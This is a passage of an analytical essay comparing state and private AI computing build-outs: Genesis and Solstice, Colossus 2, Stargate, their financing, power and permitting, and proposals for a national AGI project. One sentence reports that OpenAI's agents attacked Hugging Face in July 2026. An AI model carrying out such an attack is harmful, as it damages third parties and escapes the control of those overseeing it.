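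The projects are much narrower. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that researchers will use Lux, the first supercomputer dedicated to Genesis, to design fusion plants, build custom models for new materials and forecast river flows. Researchers who need a general language model can use an existing one through a service at Argonne National Laboratory.

Genesis is therefore a state-run science programme, and it would be an exaggeration to call it an AGI project. A president could redirect it towards AGI with another order, but it would then need a machine large enough for a frontier training run. Solstice is the only one announced so far.

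### Equinox and Solstice

The Department announced Solstice and a smaller machine, Equinox, both for Argonne, four weeks before the Genesis order. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000, and construction of Equinox was to begin immediately. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026.

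Equinox seems to have missed that date, since in November 2026 Tom's Hardware called Lux the first dedicated Genesis machine. Argonne National Laboratory's undated web page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages".

Nobody has said publicly who will own Solstice. The Department's announcement mentioned "shared investments and shared computing power" but gave no price. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, found it unclear who was paying or where the machine would be installed.

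In July 2026, Argonne published a request for information asking companies and universities how to build and finance a centre with 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for AI). *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to supply chips and that Argonne wants at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months. The centre is probably Solstice under a new name, since the two match in size, site and chip supplier. Argonne hopes to use little taxpayer money, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026).

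Solstice, the government's largest AI supercomputer, may not belong to the government if investors finance and own most of it. Pilz and colleagues count a privately owned machine as private unless a government provides more than 25% of its funding. By that rule, Solstice could add to the private share of AI computing power.

Lux already operates under a similar arrangement. AMD paid part of the cost, and Oak Ridge runs the machine. About half of its computing time supports Genesis, and the rest is available to AMD. Lux is part of a $1 billion deal for two machines. The larger one, Discovery, is due in 2028.

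### How Solstice compares with private machines

The chips planned for Solstice may have changed since the announcement. gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, a machine-written summary of an Nvidia blog post, says that Solstice will use Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA (2026), in the summary of its June 2026 release on Vera Rubin supercomputers, names two American laboratories, Los Alamos and the energy research computing centre at Berkeley, but not Argonne. Since no official document confirms the change and the Department's announcement specifies Blackwell, Blackwell is the safer assumption for now.

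A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's data. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would deliver 10²⁰ FLOP/s and finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 58 days. The table gives the same calculation for other machines, assuming each runs nothing else.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | 3,500 | 11 years |
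| Lux | about 10,000 | 4 years |
| Frontier | 14,600 | 2.7 years |
| El Capitan | about 44,000 | 11 months |
| Colossus | 200,000 | 72 days |
| Solstice, as announced | about 250,000 | 58 days |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.1 million | 13 days |

Official speed figures make Solstice look much faster than this. Nvidia promised 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) for Solstice and Equinox together, or 20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, eight times the rate used here. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* explains that such figures come from very low-precision arithmetic and should not be compared with Top500 scores. A Vera Rubin version of Solstice alone would reach 5,000 exaflops, according to gentic.news, or two and a half times as much per chip. If 16-bit speed rose by the same factor, which is uncertain, the run would take about 23 days.

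With Blackwell chips, Solstice would have about a quarter of the computing power that Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The gap is almost the same as that between El Capitan and Colossus a year earlier, and it will widen while Argonne looks for investors. If investors committed money at the start of 2027 and the first phase took 18 months, Solstice would open in mid-2028. If the trend fitted by Pilz and colleagues continues, the leading machine will by then have 3 million H100-equivalents, twelve times as many as Solstice.

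Solstice would still be large enough to train a very capable model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on a Texas cluster with more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA and Oracle. A government with Solstice to itself could therefore attempt a final training run on the scale of a 2026 frontier model. It would need other machines for the experiments, which take up most of a lab's computing. By 2028, the private labs will presumably have moved on to larger runs.

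### Why the public machines fell behind

The government's smaller budgets explain most of the gap. Frontier and El Capitan, its most expensive machines, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Colossus. The government seems to have spent its money well. El Capitan cost about $14,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $35,000 for Colossus, although the Colossus figure is an outside estimate and public buyers often get larger discounts.

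A company can use the revenue from one model to pay for the next machine or to attract investors who will. A national laboratory gives most of its computing time to scientists, so even a very successful machine brings in little money for a successor. The laboratory has to ask Congress, which votes on the Department's budget every year and has many other uses for the money. Argonne is seeking $6 billion from investors, ten times the cost of El Capitan, and evidently does not expect Congress to provide it.

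Procurement is also slow. In June 2025, LLNS, the contractor that runs Livermore, asked suppliers about technology for a computing centre in 2029–2030 (*RFI Technical Considerations*, 2025). At the trend rate, the leading AI supercomputer becomes about 39 times as powerful in four years. If a laboratory set a machine's performance four years ahead to match the current leader, the machine would open with under 3% of the new leader's performance. Laboratories partly avoid this by ordering chips that do not exist yet, but they still have to guess the budget.

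xAI moved much faster. In 2025 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as a plan for 550,000 chips, with the first due online within weeks. About 440,000 were in place by June 2026. Partnerships can speed up public projects too, and Lux opened little more than a year after its announcement. But it has only about 4,000 chips, and the apparent delay to Equinox suggests that a partnership is no guarantee.

Scientists also have to share these machines. The Department designed Summit for many kinds of research, and Argonne and its partners are preparing thousands of researchers to use Equinox and Solstice. A two-month training run on all of Solstice would keep them all off it for that time. On half the machine, the same run would take almost four months.

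CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, has already asked Argonne to keep access affordable for students and smaller universities. This is a reasonable request for a scientific instrument, but it conflicts with using the machine to train one enormous model. A private lab faces a similar conflict between training models and serving paying customers, but its managers can settle it themselves.

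The evidence that pay limits held the laboratories back is weaker, because contractors employ most of the laboratories' staff and can pay above the federal scale. The main federal scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers earn, so a new government agency would struggle to recruit them. Researchers also go where they can get computing power. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, and pay alone is unlikely to explain such a steep drop. A large public machine might draw some researchers back even at lower salaries.

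### What the laboratories have that companies lack

National laboratories have spent decades designing supercomputers with chipmakers. In a 2024 notice, the Department of Energy claimed that this work had produced critical components of the chips behind today's leading AI models. Even if that is true, the work gave the government no lasting lead, because chipmakers sell the results to everyone.

The laboratories' experimental facilities are harder to copy. Argonne plans to connect its new machines to the Advanced Photon Source, a very bright X-ray source that scientists use to study materials and molecules. A model could analyse a measurement and suggest the next one while the experiment was still running. The Department also holds large collections of scientific data, including nuclear weapons data that no company could lawfully collect.

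These assets would matter a great deal if AGI had to learn from experiments in the physical world. So far, though, developers have built general models mostly from text, code and very large amounts of computing, and an X-ray source is little help with that. Companies can also get some access to the laboratories' data and instruments by becoming partners, as those in Genesis have done, without giving up control of their models.

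## The private build-out of chips, data centres and power

Elon Musk's xAI began clearing land in Memphis for its Colossus 2 supercomputer at the end of February 2025. No government agency had ordered it, although it has cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation.

Companies can pay for a build-out this large because data centres earn money long before anyone builds AGI. Their owners can sell access to current models, run ordinary cloud services on the chips, or rent the chips to competitors. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026 in a $1.25 trillion deal (Nairametrics, *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion*, 2026), now mostly rents its chips out. Its AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mainly from developers such as Anthropic and Google, whose models have overshadowed SpaceX's own Grok (Sriram, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps,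 beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). Investors in Colossus 2 can profit even if Grok doesn't win and AGI never arrives, as long as demand for computing power continues.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 was again the largest AI data centre in the world at the end of November 2026, at 1,246 MW and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. Three weeks earlier, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had been the largest. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top few sites is uncertain. It also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, and a single training run may not be able to use all of a site's chips.

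Musk's own figures need more caution. He cited a figure of one gigawatt in January 2026, but satellite images at the time showed cooling equipment for only about 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. In September he put the number of chips at 550,000. He has announced two more sites across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with about 420,000 chips between them.

According to Epoch AI, the first 110,000 chips were running by October 2025, less than eight months after land clearing began, though other accounts date the opening to January 2026. Starting with an existing building saved time. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.5 GW and a total cost of $58 billion early in 2027.

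SpaceX owns the chips and pays for the expansion with rent, income from its satellite business and money raised on the stock market. It raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, and an extra allotment brought the total to $85.7 billion. In the third quarter SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on long-lived assets for AI, and $10 billion more cash left the company than came in. It had $51 billion of net cash at the end of September and expected to invest $35–40 billion in the following three months. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a British stockbroker's note, concludes that the company must raise more money within six months.

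The rent may not last the full term of the lease. Heffernan (2026), an enthusiastic investor, writes in the blog post *SpaceX* that Google's lease is worth $920 million a month until June 2029, but that either side can end it on 90 days' notice after a starting period.

### Stargate

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites under development in April, with more than 9 GW of planned capacity by 2029. That would be enough to power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much AI computing power as the world had at the end of 2025.

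OpenAI will use all seven sites, but Oracle will own the hardware at five and SoftBank at two. Specialist developers put up the buildings. OpenAI pays for the computing as it uses it. *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* (Edwards, 2025) describes a deal under which it reportedly pays Oracle $30 billion a year. The arrangement gives OpenAI an annual bill in place of an investment it could not have made alone, but leaves Oracle with the debt if OpenAI cannot pay.

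Only the first site, in Abilene, Texas, is running. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the last two opened around 1 November, 29 months after land clearing began. The table compares Abilene with Colossus 2.

| | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 550,000 in September 2026 | about 400,000 |
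| H100-equivalents, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
| Power for computing, November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 824 MW |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion in June, at 946 MW | $31.2 billion |
| Owner of the chips | SpaceX | Oracle |
| Users | Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX | OpenAI |
| Land clearing to first working chips | under 8 months | 16 months |

The second Texas site, in Shackelford County, had no computing power online in July. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects that it will cost $53 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the largest of the seven sites, in New Mexico, will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. These plans can still change. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene that would have taken the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took 900 MW next door. Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus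 from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's energy company in August 2026. If completed, the campus would exceed the 9 GW projected for the leading system of 2030.

Stargate and Colossus 2 are both private projects with limited government support. For example, the city of Abilene gave Stargate a tax abatement, and a federally owned utility supplies Colossus 2 with grid power.

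### Where the money comes from

The four largest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. After first-quarter results, their planned capital expenditure for 2026 totalled $725 billion, according to 劉 in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*. By the autumn the likely total had risen to as much as $740 billion, according to a Financial Times count cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Higher prices account for some of the rise. Meta, for example, raised its forecast in the spring partly because components had become more expensive.

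The four companies are spending $740 billion, equivalent to 2.4% of American GDP. Apollo took about 0.4% at its peak, or 0.8% on Berg and Ho's wider count. Some of the companies' money is spent outside the United States or on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the total leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and every smaller builder. If only half of the total paid for AI in the United States, that half would still equal 1.2% of GDP, three times Apollo's 0.4%.

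Profits from older businesses paid for much of the early growth, but they no longer cover the cost. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45 billion short. Among these three companies and Microsoft, only Microsoft still had cash left over, $18.6 billion.

Borrowing fills part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The richest of them can carry more debt, but Oracle, which owns most of Stargate's chips, is in a weaker position. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported in July that the rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to one notch above junk, which many cautious investors will not buy.

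Chip suppliers also finance their own customers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have agreed to back a $95 billion sale of securities by Meta, and all three bought shares in Anthropic. A supplier gives a company money, and the company spends much of it on buying or renting chips. This helps a good customer grow faster as long as demand for AI is real, but if demand falls, the supplier loses both the sales and the value of its stake. Critics suspect that these circular deals make demand look stronger than it is.

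Customers now supply large sums too. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone. It spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half and about $5 billion in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. One investor source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion in October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

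AI labs have raised their largest single sums by selling shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic Set to Begin Trading as a $1.5 Trillion Company*, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia added $26 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the offering the biggest in history, though SpaceX's was slightly larger once its extra allotment is included.

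In a single funding round, Anthropic raised most of what a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would receive in a year, without needing a legislature's approval.

### Could one company pay for the 2030 machine?

If the trend continues, the leading machine of June 2030 would cost about $290 billion, including its building, and need 9 GW of power. Including cooling, the two working sites, Colossus 2 and Abilene, each cost about $26–27 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 9 GW would cost roughly $240 billion. Hargreaves Lansdown uses $30–50 billion per gigawatt, which gives $270–450 billion.

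At present spending levels, private companies could afford the 2030 machine. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Alphabet about $200 billion. If construction took two years, as at Abilene, even a $450 billion machine would cost $225 billion a year, little more than Amazon's planned spending. Amazon could not put all of that into one machine, because its other customers also need data centres. But partners can split the cost, as they do in Stargate, and the owner can rent out the chips between training runs.

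A single company probably couldn't finance a $1 trillion machine. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to invest up to $1.16 trillion between them in 2027, which would leave them $163 billion short of cash. If AGI required a machine that expensive, a government's greater power to borrow could decide who builds it first.

Something other than money may stop a company well before then. The number of chips looks manageable, since Musk's plan for Colossus 2 was 1.2 million by the end of 2026, already more than half of the 2 million in the projection. Power looks harder, because a single 9 GW machine would need almost half the combined capacity of the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which is 20.4 GW including cooling. SpaceX wants to add 10 GW in 2027 alone. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the plan is feasible, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX säger sig kunna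 bygga mer datorkapacitet än Google*. At Hargreaves Lansdown's prices, the 10 GW would cost at least $300 billion, about six times the cash that SpaceX had in September.

Shareholders may lose patience first. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after their third-quarter results, despite record profits. Alphabet's shares fell 13%. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion a month later, and investors then paid a price that implied $1.5 trillion. A company that needs new money every year is more exposed to such swings than a ministry with an approved budget.

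### Electricity, permits and the Texas pause

A company that wants power for a data centre can ask for a grid connection, build its own plant, or take over an existing supply. The grid is usually the cheapest source and the slowest to arrange. An on-site gas plant avoids the wait, but the owner has to find turbines and get an air-pollution permit. Buying the output of an existing power station, or a site that already has a connection, is quick but may leave others short of power. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) gives the example of a Texas bitcoin mine with its own supply that has done better than several proposed gas sites, which still have no customers.

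Colossus 2 started on gas power, and the Tennessee Valley Authority connected it to the grid around the end of November 2026. Musk said the link would provide almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm the figure (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). By then SpaceX had 89 gas turbines in Mississippi that could generate about 2.5 GW, though its permits will eventually limit it to about half of that.

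Opponents have fought the turbines without stopping them. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued, alleging that the company built and ran the plant without permits. The Justice Department tried to block the suit, but a court refused. Mississippi regulators separately sought about $6.1 million in penalties, less than 0.02% of what Colossus 2 had cost by June, because construction had started before a stormwater permit took effect.

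Texas shows how much more a state government can do. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott effectively froze new grid connections for data centres. The queue for large connections had reached 474 GW, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Much of the queue was speculative, and some developers had applied in several places for the same project. The grid operator, ERCOT, began an audit to find out which projects were real. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and other permits for data centres.

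The freeze did not stop projects with their own power plants, which needed no grid connection, and construction continued at the Stargate site in Shackelford County. The environmental agency returned to normal permit reviews on 16 November, before the audit was finished. Soon afterwards it approved 620 gas engines at Shackelford with a total capacity of 2.6 GW. The site's earlier permit, for 709 MW, had covered less than half of its needs, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Texas data centres now hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, almost three times what the projected 2030 machine would need.

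The pause lasted about two months for permits, a short delay for projects that take two years or more. The next one may be longer, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to halt all data-centre permits until Texas has new safeguards. She accepts that she cannot stop projects that already have permits, so developers have a strong reason to get them before she takes office on 19 January 2027. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4–8 GW of gas power by then.

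Governments can already block much of the private build-out, and doing so takes very few resources. This power doesn't give them computing capacity of their own. A state-run project could get priority for permits and grid connections, but it would have to buy the same turbines and transformers as everyone else.

### Can revenue support the spending?

Sceptics argue that customers will never pay enough to justify the investment. If chips and buildings last five years on average, the $740 billion of 2026 spending costs the four companies about $150 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. If Bank of America is right about 2027, that year's spending adds more than $230 billion a year, bringing the total to about $380 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, and OpenAI's annualised figure is $50 billion. Together they come to less than a third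 of the annual cost in the sceptics' calculation.

Adding the rent Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and SpaceX would count the same money twice, because Anthropic pays it from its revenue or investors' funds. The labs also face pressure to cut prices. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that more cuts were possible. Google's managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

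Defenders of the spending reply that the calculation leaves out revenue growth and most of the cloud companies' customers, who include thousands of other businesses. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, and Microsoft's grew by 48%. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in one quarter. If the two labs' combined revenue grew at that rate, it would pass $380 billion in about nine months. If it doubled each year instead, reaching that level would take about 20 months.

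Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence for those who defend the spending. Its revenue was less than twice its computing costs in the first half of the year and more than three times those costs in the third quarter. But nobody knows how long this growth can last, and much of the equipment the labs will have to pay for is not yet running. Revenue may still prove able to support the spending, but the present figures show that the companies are relying on at least another year or two of exceptional growth.

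### If investment falls

A collapse in private investment would help a state-run rival in some ways. Chips that now have a waiting list would become available, as would experienced engineers and half-built sites that already have permits. A programme with the same share of GDP as the atomic bomb project would have about a sixth of what the four largest companies now invest combined, but almost as much as they do if they cut their spending by four-fifths.

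Other companies would probably buy the bargains first, though. When OpenAI gave up its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft moved in next door, and such a company can decide in weeks. Labs could also keep training at the present scale on the machines that already exist, while a government starting from nothing would need years to match them.

A crash deep enough to stop the richest companies would also hurt the government. Tax revenue would fall, and legislators who had just watched investors lose trillions of dollars on AI might not want to spend public money on it. Chipmakers would have less to invest in the next generation of chips, which a state project would need as much as a private one.

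A crash would be more likely to produce a government project through a rescue. A government that lends to a failing lab, or to the company that owns its data centres, can ask for shares, a seat on the board or first use of the chips in return. If the government took only shares, the lab would be state-backed but not state-run.

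## The proposal for an American national AGI project

Several Americans have argued that the government will, or should, take charge of AGI development while the private labs are still thriving. Their main worry is security, because they think an AGI that could decide a war is too dangerous to leave with companies whose networks foreign spies can enter. Their proposals differ a good deal in what the state would own and run.

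### Aschenbrenner, the Commission and Gladstone AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, predicted in the chapter "The Project" of *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

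Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the cloud companies, the labs and the government, and doesn't think literal nationalisation is necessary. The labs would have roughly the role that Boeing or Lockheed Martin has as a defence contractor. But he also expects the government to command the project and keep the military uses for itself, which would make it state-run in most important respects. Companies would get the civilian uses later, much as Boeing went from bombers to airliners.

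He presents all this as a forecast and compares it to the American response to Covid in the spring of 2020. Most officials ignored the virus until it was close, and then Congress approved spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks. He thinks a frightening demonstration of AI, such as an autonomous attack on critical computer systems, would have a similar effect. Officials would conclude that no company can keep Chinese intelligence out on its own, and that no chief executive should personally command such a weapon.

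In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved. The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much stricter definition than OpenAI's.

The Commission proposed two main tools. The executive branch would get money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would also give AI equipment a DX rating, its highest priority level, which would require suppliers to fill the project's orders before anyone else's. The Commission gave no budget and did not settle who would own the model. Since companies would still do the work, the programme looks state-directed rather than state-run,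 despite its name. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that a year later the Commission put a new federal body for economic statecraft at the top of its list of recommendations.

The most detailed version is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It draws on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with lab researchers, intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and builders of data centres. Harris and Harris concluded that the Department of Energy was the most suitable agency to oversee a project. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run one day to day. Gladstone AI therefore proposes a public-private partnership in which the labs do the research, while the government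 supervises them and handles security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

Private investors would keep funding more capable models and earn a return on any the project could safely sell. The state would pay for security and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Harris and Harris doubted that the state could pay for everything, because the largest cloud companies' expected spending of $300 billion in 2025 already equalled almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. Their 2026 spending of $740 billion would be over 40% of a budget that size.

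| | Aschenbrenner | The Commission | Gladstone AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | One team from the merged labs | Companies under contract | Labs in a partnership |
| What the state runs | The whole project, through a joint venture | Contracts and priority for supplies | Supervision, security and the chain of command |
| Who pays | Mostly Congress | Congress, sum not given | Investors, with the state paying for security and oversight |
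| Degree of state involvement | Close to state-run | State-directed | State-directed |

### Aschenbrenner's dates in December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. As of December 2026, the labs have not merged, Congress has not approved trillions of dollars in spending, and there is no sign of a secure research site. The Genesis Mission is a science programme, to which several leading developers have pledged computing worth $2.4 billion, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is about 1% of what Epoch AI assumes a national project would spend in a year.

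His economic forecasts have been more accurate. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone are now earning at a combined rate of about $118 billion a year. He also expected a cluster costing over $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, and Colossus 2 should reach a cost of $58 billion early in 2027.

The frightening demonstration also came on time, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But much of the alarm that followed was about AI development moving too fast. According to Townhall, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, and a majority in one September poll wanted to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) immediately. The White House got the companies to agree voluntarily to accept outside evaluators. In November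 the attorney general, Todd Blanche, announced a task force to protect American AI from foreign theft and misuse, and said that "American innovators" would continue to power its development (Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

This makes the early part of Aschenbrenner's range look wrong, but it doesn't refute him, because the range runs to the end of 2028 and his Covid example is about how suddenly a government can change its mind. A project on his scale would also need a vote from the Congress that takes office in January, in which Democrats will control both houses while Donald Trump remains president. Congress could approve the money in weeks, as it did in 2020, but construction would take much longer.

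### Epoch AI's estimate of the largest possible training run

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could manage if money and political support were no obstacle. Their main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times their estimate for Grok 3, then the largest known run. They define such a project as one that the US government starts, that pools private computing power, and that spends about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peak. They do not recommend or predict such a project.

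One of their two calculations starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, which is their figure for NASA's peak share of GDP in today's money. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, leaving $195 billion a year for chips and the surrounding equipment. At 2025 prices, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of 16-bit computing power, which puts an H100 and its share of that equipment at about $45,000. They assume a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year.

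| Year | Hardware spending | 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $195 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| 2 | $195 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| 3 | $195 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Total | $586 billion | | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s |

The total equals about 17 million H100s. Berg and Ho double it because they expect the project to train with 8-bit numbers, then multiply by 40% utilisation and by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days:

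**1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP**

Their other calculation counts the chips that American companies would own anyway. They value the AI hardware already in the country in 2025 at about $99 billion, after depreciation. They then extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and assume that the United States keeps its share of the world's AI computing, which adds about $230 billion a year, almost the same as the Apollo budget. By the end of 2027 the country would have 27 million H100-equivalents, which Berg and Ho calculate could together perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

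That result is too high if the assumptions from the budget calculation also apply here. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require about 64% utilisation, which would be exceptional for a run of any size. If this is a mistake, it matters little, because the corrected figure is almost the same as the headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

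Berg and Ho describe the national project as about two years ahead of schedule because an earlier Epoch AI study projected training runs of this size around the end of the decade. That projection was based on training compute growing about fourfold a year. At the more recent estimate of fivefold, private labs would get from Grok 3's size to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by about the end of 2028, and the project's lead would shrink to one year.

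### What pooling the chips would add

Without buying any chips, a government could speed up the largest training run by pooling the American supply, which is now divided among several competing companies. Berg and Ho estimate that the merged project would have four to five times as much computing power as the leading developer would otherwise have. If it devoted the same fraction of its chips to its largest run as the labs do now, that run would also be four to five times as large.

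At fivefold growth a year, a gain of four to five times is worth 10 to 12 months of growth. The government can get this gain only once, because after the merger the project needs new chips to grow, as the separate companies did.

Reaching the headline figure would take much more than a merger, because every AI chip in the country would have to work on one training run for 100 days. Chatbots, coding assistants and paid AI services for businesses would all stop, and so would every experiment. Townhall cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for users. If that share held for the whole pool and the government kept those services going, the remaining 60% could do a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would still leave no chips for experiments, which would have to be done earlier on chips the project already controlled.

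Pooling might save computing power in another way, because labs keep their methods secret and probably repeat many of one another's failed experiments. Nobody outside the labs can say how much they duplicate. But experiments take most of a lab's computing power, so cutting them even modestly could save more than an extra final training run would use.

### Does the run need 7.4 GW or 18 GW?

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They start from the rated power of a server with eight H100s, which is 10,200 watts, or about 1.3 kW per chip. They then add 10% for cooling and other losses, and reduce the total because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. This gives about 18.5 GW, which they multiply by a utilisation of 0.4 to get 7.4 GW.

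That last step is very hard to defend. A chip at 40% utilisation still uses power during the other 60% of the time, when it is moving data to and from its memory and exchanging results with other chips. Even if the average draw did fall well below the maximum, the site would need generators and cables big enough for peak draw.

Comparing the estimate with actual machines is a useful check:

| Machine or estimate | Power per H100-equivalent |
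|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 1.5 kW |
| Colossus 2, November 2026, computing hardware only | 0.83 kW |
| Berg and Ho without the final step (18.5 GW) | 0.69 kW |
| Trend for the leading machine of June 2030 | 0.45 kW |
| Berg and Ho as published (7.4 GW) | 0.27 kW |

The published figure would require chips in 2027 to be far more efficient than the trend would make them in 2030. At Colossus 2's power use per H100-equivalent, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 22 GW, excluding cooling. About 18 GW is therefore a reasonable estimate, though perhaps slightly low, since the pool would include many older chips.

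The correction weakens Berg and Ho's argument that power would not hold the project back. The 8.8 GW of new gas plants they cited as planned for 2027 would be enough for a 7.4 GW site but would supply less than half of what an 18.5 GW site needs. They also suggested expanding a large site in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and taking the extra electricity from nearby power stations. They calculated that expanding to 7.4 GW would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 GW, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. Texans might tolerate that in a national emergency, but Pennsylvania would have to give up more than a quarter of its generating capacity or import replacement power from other states.

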